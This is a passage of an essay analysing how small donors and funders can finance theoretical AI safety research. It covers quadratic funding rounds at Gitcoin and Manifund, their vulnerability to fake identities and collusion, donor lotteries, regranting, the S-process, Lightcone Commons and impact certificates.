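Charitable donors don't meet the condition that donors are selfish. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) prove in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that if donors also care about other people who benefit, the formula pays out too much, because it counts the same benefit again for every sympathiser who gives. If the 2,083 backers of the Gray family's campaign had given just $10 each, for example, the formula would have entitled the project to about $43 million, even though very few children had that form of the disease. The research might have been worth that much for other reasons, but no one could have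 learned that from the formula.

When the matching pool is fixed, a group whose members care about one another's projects can draw money away from smaller groups with as much to gain. Abstract safety work could get too much or too little, because altruistic donors inflate its total and the many beneficiaries who don't give aren't counted in it.

The formula can add up people's valuations efficiently, but it doesn't make them more accurate. If 200 people overestimate a weak project and donate to it, the sponsor's matching funds give that project even more money.

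A fixed pool weakens the theoretical result less than one might expect. In the example, the pool covers about a quarter of the subsidies. If donors take that rate as given, backers of the dig will stop giving when another dollar of funding is worth about $4 to the group. This is far above the ideal of $1, but without matching they would stop at $200.

Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, points out that a sponsor with limited money should spend it so that the last dollar does equal good everywhere, and that scaling every subsidy down by the same factor does not achieve this. The equivalent figure for the alignment project is about $3, so according to the theory the dig should receive even more than $96,600. Pasquini (2022), in *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding*, shows that the sponsor can fix this by keeping the donors' gifts, perhaps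 for the next round's pool, and giving projects only matching money. Donors would then be paying to vote, and some might object that their gift never reaches the project they chose.

### Gitcoin's early rounds

Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform mainly for open-source software connected with the Ethereum blockchain, was the first major user of the formula. Its rounds usually last two or three weeks. Gitcoin or a volunteer manager vets the projects, donors give what they like, and the platform then divides the pool.

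Pasquini studied two rounds from late 2020. In the first, 1,234 people made 8,450 gifts to 249 projects. Half the gifts were under $5, and only 3% were over $100. The average gift was about $25, compared with $73 for technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The typical donor spread roughly $20 over three projects.

The formula multiplies small gifts spread over many projects the most, so the subsidies it implied far exceeded the matching pools. In the main categories, they passed the money available in less than four days, and by the end of the first round they were 12 to 20 times the size of the pool. In the next round, with four times as many donors and smaller pools, they were about 50 times the pool in two main categories and 120 times in the category for community projects, where the formula implied around $12 million in subsidies and sponsors had provided $100,000.

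At that point, matching corrects very little free-riding. If a project has 200 equal backers, an extra dollar from one of them raises its total funding by $200 when the subsidy is paid in full, but by only about $2.70 when the pool covers 1/120 of the subsidy.

Midway through the first round, new sponsors unexpectedly raised three matching pools by 25%, from $120,000 to $150,000 each. Pasquini found no clear change in how much people gave, probably because the implied subsidies were already so large that the extra money hardly changed the match on a new gift.

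Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who managed rounds at Gitcoin, and six complained that the formula favoured the most popular projects. One thought some winners were better at marketing than at building software. Another said donors have no time to read every description, so the result depends on "how many people are able to recall your project's name". The same manager thought this advantage was temporary, however, because a project could attract attention once or twice but would lose support if it delivered nothing.

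A theorist would find a quadratic round difficult for the same reasons as Experiment.com. A popular project in a quadratic round also takes money away from other projects, which a popular fossil dig on Experiment.com does not do.

### False identities and mutual backing

Because the formula rewards the number of donors, it also rewards people who pretend to be several donors. If one backer of the alignment project spread the same $2,000 over 200 false accounts, the project would tie with the fossil dig and receive $50,000 from the pool.

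A fraudster could also invent the project. Suppose someone poses as 20 people and gives $10 from each account to a fake project that pays into their own bank account. The formula implies a total of $4,000. If the pool covers a tenth of the subsidy, the fraudster pays in $200 and gets back $580. Buterin and colleagues use a similar example but leave out the unmatched part of the gifts, so they put the return at $400. They also conclude that a fraudster would need more than ten identities to make a profit at this rate, but two are enough when projects keep their gifts, as they do at Gitcoin.

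Real people can collude to the same end, but a large group will probably fall apart unless its members can watch and punish one another. If 100 people each gave $1,000 to a project they secretly controlled, and the pool again covered a tenth of the subsidy, each would get back roughly $10,000. But a member who quietly kept the $1,000 would still collect almost the same payout and end up about $800 better off than by taking part.

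Friendly projects can increase each other's funding without a secret agreement. Suppose two research teams each have $100 to give. If each gives $50 to its own project and $50 to the other team's, both projects are entitled to $200, compared with $100 if each team gives only to itself. But if one team accepts the other's $50 and gives all $100 to its own project, it gets about $291 and its partner gets $50. Both teams therefore have a reason to cheat in a single round. Gitcoin held rounds every two or three months, however, so a team that cheated once could expect nothing from its partner the next time.

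Pasquini estimates that at least 20% of the gifts project teams made to other projects came back in this way. Some of this giving was probably innocent, since people who build related software often admire and use each other's work. The same pattern would be hard to interpret in a field as small as agent foundations, where nearly every potential donor knows the researchers and many are researchers themselves.

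### Checking donors and discounting groups

Identity checks are the basic protection. Gitcoin worked with Giveth, another donation platform, on its 24th round in October 2025. Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* reports that donors had to pass a check by Passport, a tool that looks for evidence that a real, separate person controls an account. Only gifts above $1 qualified for matching.

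Buterin and colleagues also recommend auditing small groups that receive large subsidies. They suggest letting people pay to reduce a project's total, so that anyone who spotted a fraud could act against it. When Manifund planned its own quadratic round, it leaned against allowing such payments, partly because they might cause quarrels.

Identity checks cannot stop real people from acting together. Miller and colleagues therefore designed a version of the formula, often called cluster matching, that discounts donors who give alike. In the original formula, every pair of donors adds to the subsidy. Cluster matching uses pairs of groups instead, and for each pair it counts support only from people who belong to one group but not the other. A project does well if it appeals to groups that otherwise have little in common.

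Gitcoin did not know enough about its donors to sort them by nationality or profession, so it treated the supporters of each project as a group. Someone who splits their money between three projects belongs partly to all three groups. Under this version, 50 people who back exactly the same projects no longer increase the match on one another's gifts.

Under this method, a donor who gives to only one project attracts no matching for it. If the 200 backers of the fossil dig gave only to the dig, and the eight backers of the alignment project gave only to that project, neither project would receive matching funds.

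From late 2023, Gitcoin let each round's managers choose between the original formula, cluster matching and a blend. Miller and colleagues report that 32 of 38 rounds used cluster matching or the blend, distributing about $4 million. All eight managers they interviewed thought cluster matching divided money better than the original formula. In simulations with 25 imaginary donors, it also produced more total benefit at every level of altruism they tried. The researchers were testing their own invention and interviewed few managers, but none of those interviewed worked for Gitcoin, and most managers chose the method when they had an alternative.

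Cluster matching also seems to protect against fraud. Giveth searched the 2025 round by hand for fake accounts that had passed the identity check. Removing them made no practical difference to the results once cluster matching was applied.

Half of the managers worried that cluster matching gave people less reason to take part, since a new donor no longer guaranteed a larger match. One also objected that it penalizes people who independently reach the same conclusion. That would be a serious flaw in a round for technical research, because if thirty specialists read the proposals carefully and agreed on the best five, cluster matching would reduce the match much as if they had colluded.

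### Gitcoin's rounds in 2024 and 2025

Recent rounds show how much money the public adds when a sponsor offers generous matching. Luz (2025), in *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective*, compares Gitcoin's 22nd, 23rd and 24th rounds, known as GG22, GG23 and GG24. The figures for GG24 cover its two quadratic rounds for open-source software:

| | Donors | Given by donors | Matching pool | Pool per dollar given |
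|---|---|---|---|---|
| GG22 (October–November 2024) | 28,190 | $294,972 | $1,518,000 | $5.15 |
| GG23 (April 2025) | 9,991 | $95,278 | $600,000 | $6.30 |
| GG24 (October 2025) | 1,286 | $36,657 | $300,000 | $8.18 |

The number of donors fell by 95% in a year. Matching became more generous relative to the gifts, so a lack of matching doesn't explain the fall. Part of the fall came from a narrower scope, since GG22 had 496 projects and GG24 had 64. Luz also mentions donation fatigue and unsteady cryptocurrency markets.

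Another part of the explanation may be that some of the earlier donors were not separate people. The average gift was $2.23 in GG22 and $12.05 in GG24, where gifts of $1 or less were not matched. Gitcoin's *GG22 Results & Recap* (2024) describes cluster matching and a check of each account's history as defences against false accounts, but nobody can be sure how many got through.

These rounds were an expensive way to raise money from the public. Even if every GG24 donor gave only because of the matching, each dollar in the matching pool brought in about 12 cents. In Giveth's own 2025 rounds, the figure ranged from 11 to 54 cents. The pool is better understood as a sponsor's grant budget, with donors' gifts serving as a survey of what to spend it on.

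Matching money was fairly concentrated in the larger of the two GG24 rounds. Gitcoin reports that 1,028 people gave $29,739 to 55 developer-tool projects. Giveth capped each project at 5% of the $200,000 matching pool, and ten projects reached the cap, so fewer than a fifth of the projects received half the matching money. They would presumably have received more without the cap.

### When effective altruists chose

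Quadratic funding might suit AI safety better if the voters already cared about it. Manifund tested something close to this in August 2024 with a round for projects that help people learn about effective altruism, meet others in the movement or do more good. Manifund's *EA Community Choice* lists 79 projects and 340 participants.

Participants did not need to spend their own money, because Manifund announced that it would give each of them between $100 and $800 to give away, with more for people who had pledged to donate 10% of their income or had worked or volunteered in the movement. These allowances totaled $100,000, which one participant said ran out within hours. Another $100,000 matched the gifts under the quadratic formula.

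The matching payments recorded by Manifund's *EA Community Choice* account total $99,230 and went to 54 projects. Four of them took 64%:

| Project | Matching money |
|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong | $24,628 |
| Act I, which studies groups of AI systems talking to one another and to people | $14,830 |
| Connect For Animals, a site for people who want to end factory farming | $14,216 |
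| New Roots Institute, which educates people about factory farming | $10,071 |

The median project received about $480. If Manifund had limited each project to 5% of the pool, as Giveth did, the top four would have received $20,000 instead of nearly $64,000.

Eleven projects mainly about AI safety received about $18,900, excluding Lightcone, whose work is broader than AI. Act I received more than three-quarters of that, and the other ten shared $4,110, about 4% of the matching money. MATS, a well-known programme that trains alignment researchers, received $1,501, and an interpretability fellowship received $575. Projects to help animals received more than $35,000.

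Act I's success is informative because its organiser was in a position much like Rapoport's, with no money for food and rent and no institution behind the work. But Act I also had an audience. According to Manifund's *Act I*, the AI systems picked up one another's personalities and refusals, and participants posted the strangest conversations on Twitter. Dozens of donors left comments. One called it "literally the most entertaining content on twitter", while another valued the research but found its progress hard to follow and asked for better write-ups. A donor could enjoy the project without being able to judge its scientific value, which is not true of a theorem about approximate internal models.

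The round was not a fair test of abstract safety work. Manifund had asked for community projects, so most theorists had no reason to enter, and participants could reasonably think that MATS already had enough money. Manifund also supplied most of the money that participants gave away, so the results are better evidence of which projects participants preferred than of how much they would donate themselves. Even so, animal projects and an entertaining AI project did far better than most AI safety projects among people who had heard all the arguments.

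The rules depended heavily on trust. Manifund mostly accepted people's own reports of their eligibility. Its founder, Chen, reasoned that nobody could withdraw the money, so a cheat could at worst direct more of it than they deserved. Participants disagreed about what counted as cheating. One warned that most people would see nothing wrong with trading small gifts between projects, and another had assumed that such trades were basically fine if both sides cared somewhat about each other's charity.

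A single large gift can still matter in these rounds. Chen mentions in Manifund's *5 homegrown EA projects, seeking small donors* that the investor Marc Andreessen gave $32,000 to one project. Under the quadratic formula, that gift carries the same weight as about 18 gifts of $100. This greatly reduces a rich donor's advantage, but most people could not find 18 friends willing to give $100 each.

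### Finding what experts overlook

The best argument for quadratic funding is that a community knows things its grantmakers do not. In *Review of Gitcoin Quadratic Funding Round 3* (2019), Buterin compared the results of this early round with the grants of the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the blockchain's development. He noted that the foundation spent overwhelmingly on technology, while Gitcoin's donors ranked EthHub, an educational resource, second. Two other educational or community projects came 14th and 17th. Buterin concluded that the foundation had made a "genuine error" in undervaluing such work.

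Buterin helped invent the formula, but he also had ties to the foundation and so had little reason to exaggerate its mistakes. Still, most members of a community know its main educational site, so a popularity contest would have produced the same ranking. Without a later measure of how useful the projects were, we cannot tell whether the crowd had better judgement or just chose familiar names.

Manifund similarly argued that "local knowledge gets lost" when a few grantmakers decide. One participant in its round found that many projects wanted small sums to support work by volunteers, and doubted that other funders were well placed to consider so many. This fits the shortage of grantmakers' time at Coefficient Giving. A participant who has used a project's website or attended its meetings can assess a request for $1,000 in minutes, while a grantmaker would first have to learn about the project.

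Act I may be an example of what this process can find. The Cooperative AI Foundation rejected Act I's application before the community gave the project the second-largest match, though the foundation may have been right to reject it.

For abstract safety work, the most promising arrangement would be a round for theory alone, open only to people who follow the field. Theorists would then compete with each other instead of with fossil digs and animal charities. The formula also works more as intended in a small round. In the first Gitcoin round that Pasquini analysed, held in 2020, one specialised category had 19 projects, 190 donors and a pool of $50,000. The formula implied subsidies of only about twice the pool in that category, compared with 12 to 20 times in the main categories.

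A sponsor who put $1 million into such a round could pay for about twenty fellows at Dovetail's rate, and a few hundred specialists, rather than one or two grantmakers, would choose them. An approach with eight committed supporters would still receive far less than one with forty. The specialists would also be friends, colleagues and rivals of the applicants, and cluster matching would handle this poorly because many of them would back the same projects for good reasons. The round might work better as a supplement to ordinary grants, for requests too small for a grantmaker to examine.

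Manifund invited anyone interested in a quadratic round for technical AI safety to get in touch. The main requirement is a sponsor.

### Who supplies the pools

Most of the money in these rounds comes from sponsors through the matching pool, which supplied 84% of what projects received in GG22 and 89% in GG24. Miller and colleagues list software foundations, charities and companies as the sources of Gitcoin's pools. Across all parts of GG24, Gitcoin contributed $1.175 million and outside partners contributed about $632,500. It was the first round in which more than a third of the matching money came from outside Gitcoin's treasury.

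The two quadratic rounds used only $300,000 of that money, or about a sixth. In the developer tools domain, Gitcoin distributed $350,000 through a method based on prediction markets and $200,000 through quadratic funding. Other parts of GG24 used further methods, including payment for past results. Gitcoin, the best-known user of quadratic funding, now treats it as one method among several. The Grants Lab unit dissolved in mid-2025, according to a budget proposal by Gitcoin (2026).

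The blockchain organisations ENS and Octant put up $80,000 for a round on Giveth in which 744 donors gave $28,890, according to Giveth's *ENS x Octant Public Goods Round Results & Wrap-up* (2025). Sponsors sometimes use a round for more than finding good projects. The Stellar Development Foundation, which promotes another blockchain, supplied a $50,000 pool for local events and workshops and also used the round to look for new leaders of its local chapters, according to Giveth's *Stellar Community Launch QF Round Results & Wrap-up* (2025).

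One anonymous donor provided all the money for Manifund's round, both the allowances and the match. The donor gave up the power to choose projects, so a researcher who had offended them could still have won funding. But the donor alone decided whether there would be a round, and Manifund decided who could enter and vote.

Small donors could in principle fund a matching pool. The Tor Project, which develops software for private internet use, has invited the public to contribute to the pool for a quadratic funding campaign supporting ten projects. At one point, the visible contributions to the pool totaled about $2,500, including one of $498 and several of $5. Chen thought a round needed at least $100,000 to be worth running and doubted that small gifts could raise that much. He encouraged people with small sums to give directly to projects.

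Giving to a matching pool also reintroduces the free-rider problem. Someone who puts $50 into a pool for AI theory pays for a small part of every project in it, including those they think are worthless, in proportions determined by other people's gifts. The formula gives people a reason to contribute to a project once the matching money is there, but no selfish reason to supply that money.

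## Small donors who delegate the choice

When someone puts $50 into a matching pool, other people's gifts determine where it goes. Donors can instead hand the decision to one person with the time or knowledge to make it. They would not have to picture or judge the research themselves, but they would still need a reason to care about it.

### Donor lotteries

In a donor lottery, people pay into a pot for charity, and a random draw decides which of them directs all of it. Someone who puts $5,000 into a $100,000 pot has a 5% chance of winning, so on average they direct $5,000, the same as if they had given alone.

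The advantage is that only the winner has to do any research. Suppose 50 hours of reading and interviews would make a person's giving 10% more effective, and that the person values an hour at $50:

| | Giving alone | Winning the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Sum to give away | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Gain from the research | $500 | $10,000 |
| Cost of the research | $2,500 | $2,500 |

Someone giving alone would spend time worth five times the benefit of the research, while the lottery winner gets back four times the value of that time. Twenty people researching separately would spend 1,000 hours in total, but the lottery takes only 50 because only the winner does the research.

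A lottery also produces sums large enough to pay a salary. At Dovetail's rate, $5,000 pays a theorist for about five weeks and $100,000 pays for two years.

If the pot has a fixed size, someone has to guarantee it. Suppose donors put only $60,000 into a $100,000 pot. The guarantor takes the remaining 40% of the tickets, which means a 60% chance of having to add $40,000 and a 40% chance of directing the donors' $60,000. The guarantor must be rich enough to cover the shortfall, but the two outcomes cancel out on average, so the guarantor gains no extra influence over where the money goes.

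Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, two researchers in the effective altruism movement, organised its first donor lottery in late 2016. Timothy Telleen-Lawton won the pot of $45,650 and took more than three years to give it all away. In the lottery a year later, the AI researcher Adam Gleave won $100,000 and gave the largest share to ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe. ALLFED had few other funders, so a busy donor with $5,000 might never have considered it.

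However, an unusual cause can go a long time without a winner who would fund it. If one entrant in twenty would fund agent foundations, that person has about a 36% chance of not winning once in twenty yearly lotteries. Small stakes lengthen the wait, since a $50 ticket in a $100,000 pot wins one time in 2,000. Donors also tend to prefer safer bets, and those who enter a lottery to fund theoretical research risk both losing the draw and funding work that fails. Most winners couldn't assess a proposal on infra-Bayesianism in 50 hours, although they could pay a specialist to do it.

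### The Long-Term Future Fund

In a pooled fund, the same people research the grants every year. The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and made grants of $5,000 to $200,000, mostly to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. One fund manager investigated each application, and the others scored it. The fund then approved applications that scored above a "funding bar", which it could raise when money was short.

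The Long-Term Future Fund took gifts from the public, but one foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), supplied about 45% of its money in 2022. To reduce this dependence, the fund announced a six-month transition in which Open Philanthropy would add $2 for every $1 from small donors, up to a total of $3.5 million. Two-thirds of the money raised this way would still have come from Open Philanthropy. Meanwhile, the fund's managers put on hold roughly the lowest-scoring 40% of the grants that had met their threshold for funding.

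By the summer of 2026 the fund also had only about one full-time employee, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* warned applicants that money might arrive late. An independent theorist who relies on a grant for salary may have to take another job if it is late.

In August 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund announced it was closing. It planned to spend most of its remaining $2.8 million or so through Lightcone Commons, a new platform for large donors. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, accepts donations, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expects it to give about $4 million in 2026.

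### Manifund's regrantors

Regranting means giving chosen individuals a budget to grant on a funder's behalf. The FTX Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune, distributed about $100 million in six months, partly through regranting, before FTX collapsed. Manifund began a much smaller programme in 2023 with about $2 million, $1.5 million of it from one anonymous donor. Its 14 regrantors each had $50,000 to $400,000 to give.

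A regrantor chooses grants alone, and Manifund (2025) says the money can reach a researcher's bank account less than a week after the regrantor recommends a grant. Manifund looks for regrantors with good taste in projects and at least five hours a month to talk to applicants, and it mostly avoids inviting people who already make grants. Its first ten regrantors for 2025 included staff of Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and METR.

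According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, regrantors have made 331 grants totalling $5.1 million, an average of about $15,400 each. Small grants in the cycle that began in spring 2025 included $600 towards presenting a poster in Tokyo and $900 to send a student to a conference. Large foundations rarely have time for requests this small.

Regrantors have also funded some abstract work. In the same cycle, $80,000 went to research on "acausal" interactions, which concern how AI systems should treat other agents they can predict but cannot contact. Another $40,000 went to a project called *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*. Together the two projects received about 6% of the $2 million that regrantors gave away. Thomas Larsen, who gave $40,000 to the acausal project, explained, "I've asked several people who I trust a lot in this space". A small donor could not have asked them. But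 such enquiries don't help a theorist whom nobody in that circle knows, and Rapoport's proposal on the same website raised nothing from regrantors or anyone else.

Manifund's best-known success was also a grant for mathematical research. In August 2023 four regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, which uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks develop during training. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) calculates that if the grant to Timaeus had been an investment in a start-up, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the programme's whole budget to date of $5.2 million.

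This is a good sign that the regrantors spotted Timaeus early, but the calculation measures how much a large funder later paid, not how much the research reduced risk. A regrantor who backed a sound idea that Coefficient Giving disliked would score zero. The same appeal features grants chosen in hindsight as the programme's best, so it cannot show how the typical grant turned out.

Regranting does spread the decisions among more people. In *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026), Manifund says that if it raises $2 million, it would like to give $50,000 to each person on a published list. That would be enough for 40 people. Hazell counts 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide, so this would be a large addition, although the new ones would work part-time and with much smaller budgets.

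Manifund's regranting programme has brought in far fewer new donors. Manifund's review of 2023 reported that projects on the site received $2.012 million in grants that year, of which donors other than the regrantors supplied only $95,000, or under 5%. Manifund now aims the programme at people who give at least $50,000 a year. In *Why self-fund your regranting*, it also invites donors who give that much to become regrantors themselves, an option meant partly for employees of AI companies who have shares to sell.

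### How the S-process weighs opinions

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets its funders follow several advisers at once through the S-process, short for "simulation process". The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that these advisers, called recommenders, state how valuable further money would be to each applicant.

Suppose a recommender compares a theorist who needs $50,000 a year with a laboratory that could use much more, and rates the value of each dollar:

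| | First $50,000 | Next $50,000 | Next $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Laboratory | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The software gives each successive dollar where the recommender values it most. If it has $100,000, it gives the theorist and the laboratory $50,000 each. If it has $200,000, the theorist still gets $50,000 and the laboratory gets $150,000, because this recommender values a second year of theory less than anything the laboratory has asked for so far.

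Funders rate the recommenders in the same way. A funder with $1 million might want to spend the first $600,000 on one recommender's favourites and divide the rest between the favourites of two others. The recommenders discuss their ratings at a series of meetings, vote on which disagreements to talk about, and revise their numbers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that in one round, which distributed about $21 million, the funders could also adjust the final amounts.

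The S-process gives unusual research a better chance than a committee vote would. One recommender who thinks agent foundations is vital can fund it from the money that funders have assigned to that recommender's judgement, even if the other four think it is hopeless. Under quadratic funding, research with a single supporter receives no matching money.

But the recommenders are short of time. In the 2026 round they faced more than 200 applications, and the fund expected each recommender to work about 30 hours, which allows about nine minutes per application. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has taken part four times, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that this was too many applications for anyone to keep in mind, and that the process "was clearly breaking down". He has consistently worked more hours than expected, sometimes several times as many. In the comments on *Lightcone Commons*, the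 platform's launch post, one participant says that recommenders have to skim every application but need not evaluate them all. Even so, a proposal that takes a paragraph just to introduce is at a disadvantage.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that twelve recommenders advised on $63.1 million in that round, all of it from Jaan Tallinn ($34.1 million) and Dustin Moskovitz ($29 million). About 40 other people can approve faster "speculation grants" from budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. The fund has therefore given dozens of people a say in its grants without adding many donors.

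The funders can also overrule the advice, so a researcher who convinces the evaluators still depends on them. In October 2026 the fund withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, because it objected to his public statements. It said that the funders would not pay the rest of the grant.

Outside donors can join through matching. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), applicants could take part of their funding as a pledge to match other donors' gifts, at rates such as 50 cents or $3 for each dollar. The software favoured applicants who did. One purpose was to make grantees less dependent on the fund. But a theorist with no audience would take a risk by choosing a match over a grant.

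### Splitting the bill at Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to bring a version of the S-process to more funders. His announcement describes two principles: funders pay first for what they value most, and funders who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in the round.

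Suppose one funder is giving away $900,000 and another $100,000, and both want a theorist to receive $50,000.

1. Together they are giving $1 million, so the larger funder accounts for 90% and the smaller for 10%.
2. The larger funder pays $45,000 and the smaller pays $5,000.
3. A 5% fee adds $2,500, of which they pay $2,250 and $250. The platform keeps $1,500 and the evaluators get $1,000.

If the smaller funder thinks the theorist should have $80,000, the two still split the first $50,000 as before. The smaller funder then pays the other $30,000 alone, for a total of $35,000 before the fee.

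The rule addresses a kind of free-riding among funders. As Lightcone Commons puts it, "In nonprofit funding, everyone wants to be last", because a funder who waits may find that someone else has already paid. In the example, the larger funder could save $45,000 by pretending not to care about the theorist, if the smaller one then paid the whole bill. Mowshowitz concedes that people can game the system somewhat but thinks it would be obvious who was doing so. That is believable for ten funders who read one another's evaluations, but nobody would notice one of ten thousand small donors doing it.

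The arithmetic would work for small sums. A third donor with $1,000 who joined the same two funders would pay about $50 of the $50,000 grant. But Habryka invites people who give away at least $100,000 a year and who think there is a substantial probability that they will distribute $50,000 in the coming round. He also recommends that donors spend about ten hours learning which evaluators to trust, or 50 hours if they want to choose projects directly. Even ten hours is excessive for a gift of $1,000, though it is reasonable for a gift of $100,000.

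Researchers who cannot wait for a funding round can ask a "direct grantor", someone to whom a funder has given a budget for immediate grants. If a direct grantor gives a theorist $10,000, the first $10,000 awarded to the same project in the next round goes back into the grantor's budget. If the project receives nothing in that round, the theorist keeps the money and the grantor has less to spend.

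Habryka's list of expected funders for the first round had eight names or entries:

| Funder | Expected contribution |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave as much |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| An anonymous donor | At least $3 million |
| Another anonymous donor | At least $2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | About $2 million |
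| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | About $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | About $100,000 |

Tallinn and Moskovitz account for about 62% of the $24.3 million on this list. By 1 November the round had grown, and the platform expected to grant about $45 million. At that point it named six funders, having dropped the anonymous donors from the list, and gave amounts only for the two pooled funds. It has since settled the grants.

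Small donors could take part only through earlier gifts to one of those pooled funds. The two funds' roughly $4 million would be about 9% of $45 million. Some of that money came from large donors, so the share from small donors must be below 9%, unless some of their money reached the round another way.

The platform may still be good for theorists. Its evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who take abstract alignment research more seriously than most grantmakers do. Lightcone Infrastructure also runs the Corrigibility Research Fund, for work on how to build AI systems that accept correction. More than 100 people applied to its first round, and eight of them shared $132,000. They received an average of $16,500 each, about four months' pay at Dovetail's rate. Far more people evidently want to do such work than the fund can support, although it is unclear how many of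 the rejected proposals were good.

### Does delegation bring in more donors?

Most of these arrangements set their minimum gift far above what a small donor can afford:

| Arrangement | Who can take part |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Accepts donations |
| Manifund's regranting programme | Aimed at donors of $50,000 or more a year |
| Lightcone Commons | People giving away $100,000 or more a year |
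| Longview's private funds | People giving more than $100,000 |
| Partnerships with Coefficient Giving | People giving more than $250,000 a year |

Lightcone Commons holds an introductory call with each funder and shares confidential applications with them. Its standard 5% fee on a $1,000 gift would be $50, which would barely pay for the call. A pooled fund can accept small gifts much more cheaply because its donors don't read the applications.

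Delegation can widen the donor base among the rich. The Astralis Foundation, which supports work on AI safety in Europe and Asia, pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries. It says that none of them dominates, and it refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. According to an August 2026 job advertisement, it had mobilised more than $60 million that year. Its donors might well keep giving if AI shares crashed, but the foundation concentrates on policy, international cooperation and training rather than theory.

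Donors who delegate also have to decide whom to trust, and the available evaluators know one another well. Mowshowitz advises both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. Richard Ngo has been a regrantor at Manifund and is now an evaluator at Lightcone Commons. The other evaluators there include Habryka and the heads of the Long-Term Future Fund and its successor. Telleen-Lawton, who won the first donor lottery, is now one of Lightcone Commons' funders. Manifund's regrantors gave $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure in the 2025 cycle.

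In a small field, the people best able to judge a theorem are bound to know its author, so these ties are not evidence of favouritism. Several regrantors also disclosed their connections when they gave. But the evaluators have read the same arguments for years and may make the same mistakes, so a donor who splits $1,000 between three of them gets less independent advice than it appears. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has tried to avoid this by running separate Freedom and Fairness tracks. The Fairness recommenders in 2024 included Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, and in 2026 the Fairness Track accounted for $8 million of the $63.1 million recommended.

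A donor from outside the field who cannot tell whether infra-Bayesianism is promising probably cannot tell whether Yudkowsky or Mowshowitz is a good judge of it either. The donor could look at a judge's past grants, but it may take decades to learn which grants for theoretical work were wise. Regrantors at Manifund publish their reasons, which helps a donor see how they think but not whether they are right.

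Ordinary charities let donors fund research without having to study the researchers. Donors to the ALS Association and members of the Planetary Society let others choose the research, but they already had a reason to give, such as a friend's dare or an interest in space. For nine years, the Long-Term Future Fund offered the same convenience to anyone worried about AI, yet one foundation provided nearly half its money in 2022.

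## Paying for results after the fact

Regrantors and the managers of pooled funds have to guess in advance which research will succeed. Retroactive funding means payment for work already done, in proportion to its judged value, so the funder can wait until there is something to judge. It works roughly like this:

1. A funder promises to pay for good work of some kind and names the judges.
2. The researcher works unpaid, or an investor covers the costs in exchange for a claim on any later payment.
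3. The researcher finishes the work or gives up.
4. The judges decide how much the result is worth.
5. The funder pays whoever holds the claim.

Buterin, who also helped invent quadratic funding, wrote the best-known case for paying for results after the fact on behalf of Optimism, a blockchain network built on Ethereum. His main argument is that "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful". A grantmaker who reads Rapoport's proposal has to guess whether Rapoport will finish, whether the mathematics will work and whether the result will matter. Once the paper exists, the grantmaker only has to judge whether the result will matter.

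Christiano and Grace (2015), in *Restrictions*, add that paying for results rewards people for doing good work rather than for being good at raising money, as grants do. They concede that somebody still has to pay for the work while it is going on, but argue that small donors or the researchers themselves can often get a project started, so that no large funder has to trust anyone in advance.

### How an impact certificate works

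In *Certificates of impact*, Christiano (2014) proposed repaying early backers through impact certificates, which are tradable claims on the credit for charitable projects. Users of the system treat owning the certificate for a theorem as equivalent to having proved it. An investor can buy a certificate before the work begins and sell it to a funder if the work turns out well.

Suppose a theorist needs $20,000 for a project. There is a 10% chance that judges will value the result at $300,000, and otherwise they will value it at nothing. On average the certificate will fetch 10% of $300,000, or $30,000. If investors are willing to pay that much for the whole certificate, the theorist can sell two-thirds of it for the $20,000 and keep the remaining third, which will bring in $100,000 if the project succeeds.

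Real investors would pay less, because they have to wait for the money, they dislike risk, and the buyer may not be there at the end. The table changes one thing at a time:

| Change to the example | Most that investors would pay |
|---|---|
| None | $30,000 |
| The funder pays after five years, and investors want 8% a year | $20,400 |
| The funder pays after ten years, and investors want 8% a year | $13,900 |
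| There is a 30% chance that no funder will buy even a successful project | $21,000 |
| One cautious investor with $100,000 in savings takes the whole risk | $13,900 |
| Ten such investors take a tenth each | $26,500 |

A "cautious" investor is someone for whom losing half their wealth would be as bad as doubling it would be good. Splitting the certificate into tenths removes most of the discount that cautious investors would demand, which gives small investors an advantage. But it doesn't shorten the wait for payment or make finding a buyer more likely. With a five-year wait and a 30% chance of no buyer, even investors who don't mind risk would pay only about $14,300, which would not cover the theorist's costs. The judges would have to value a success at about $420,000 to make the project worth backing.

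### Trials with certificates

Christiano and Grace tried buying certificates themselves in 2015, with a budget of $10,000 for the year. They had spent half of it before the last round in December, according to *Final round of the impact purchase* (2015). For that round, they asked sellers only for a one-sentence description of their work, an optional link and a price.

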